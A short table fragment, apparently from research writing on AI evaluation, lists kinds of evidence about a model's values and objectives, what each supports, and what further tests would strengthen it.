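| Choices follow the strength of a value across wordings and roles | A stable influence on choices in the situations tested | Long tasks in which the model has to act on the value |
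| Internal evidence matches behavior in new situations | A specific hypothesis about an objective | The same finding in models whose objective nobody planted |
| Small models correctly predict larger ones | Extrapolation over the range of sizes tested | New predictions at each larger scale |
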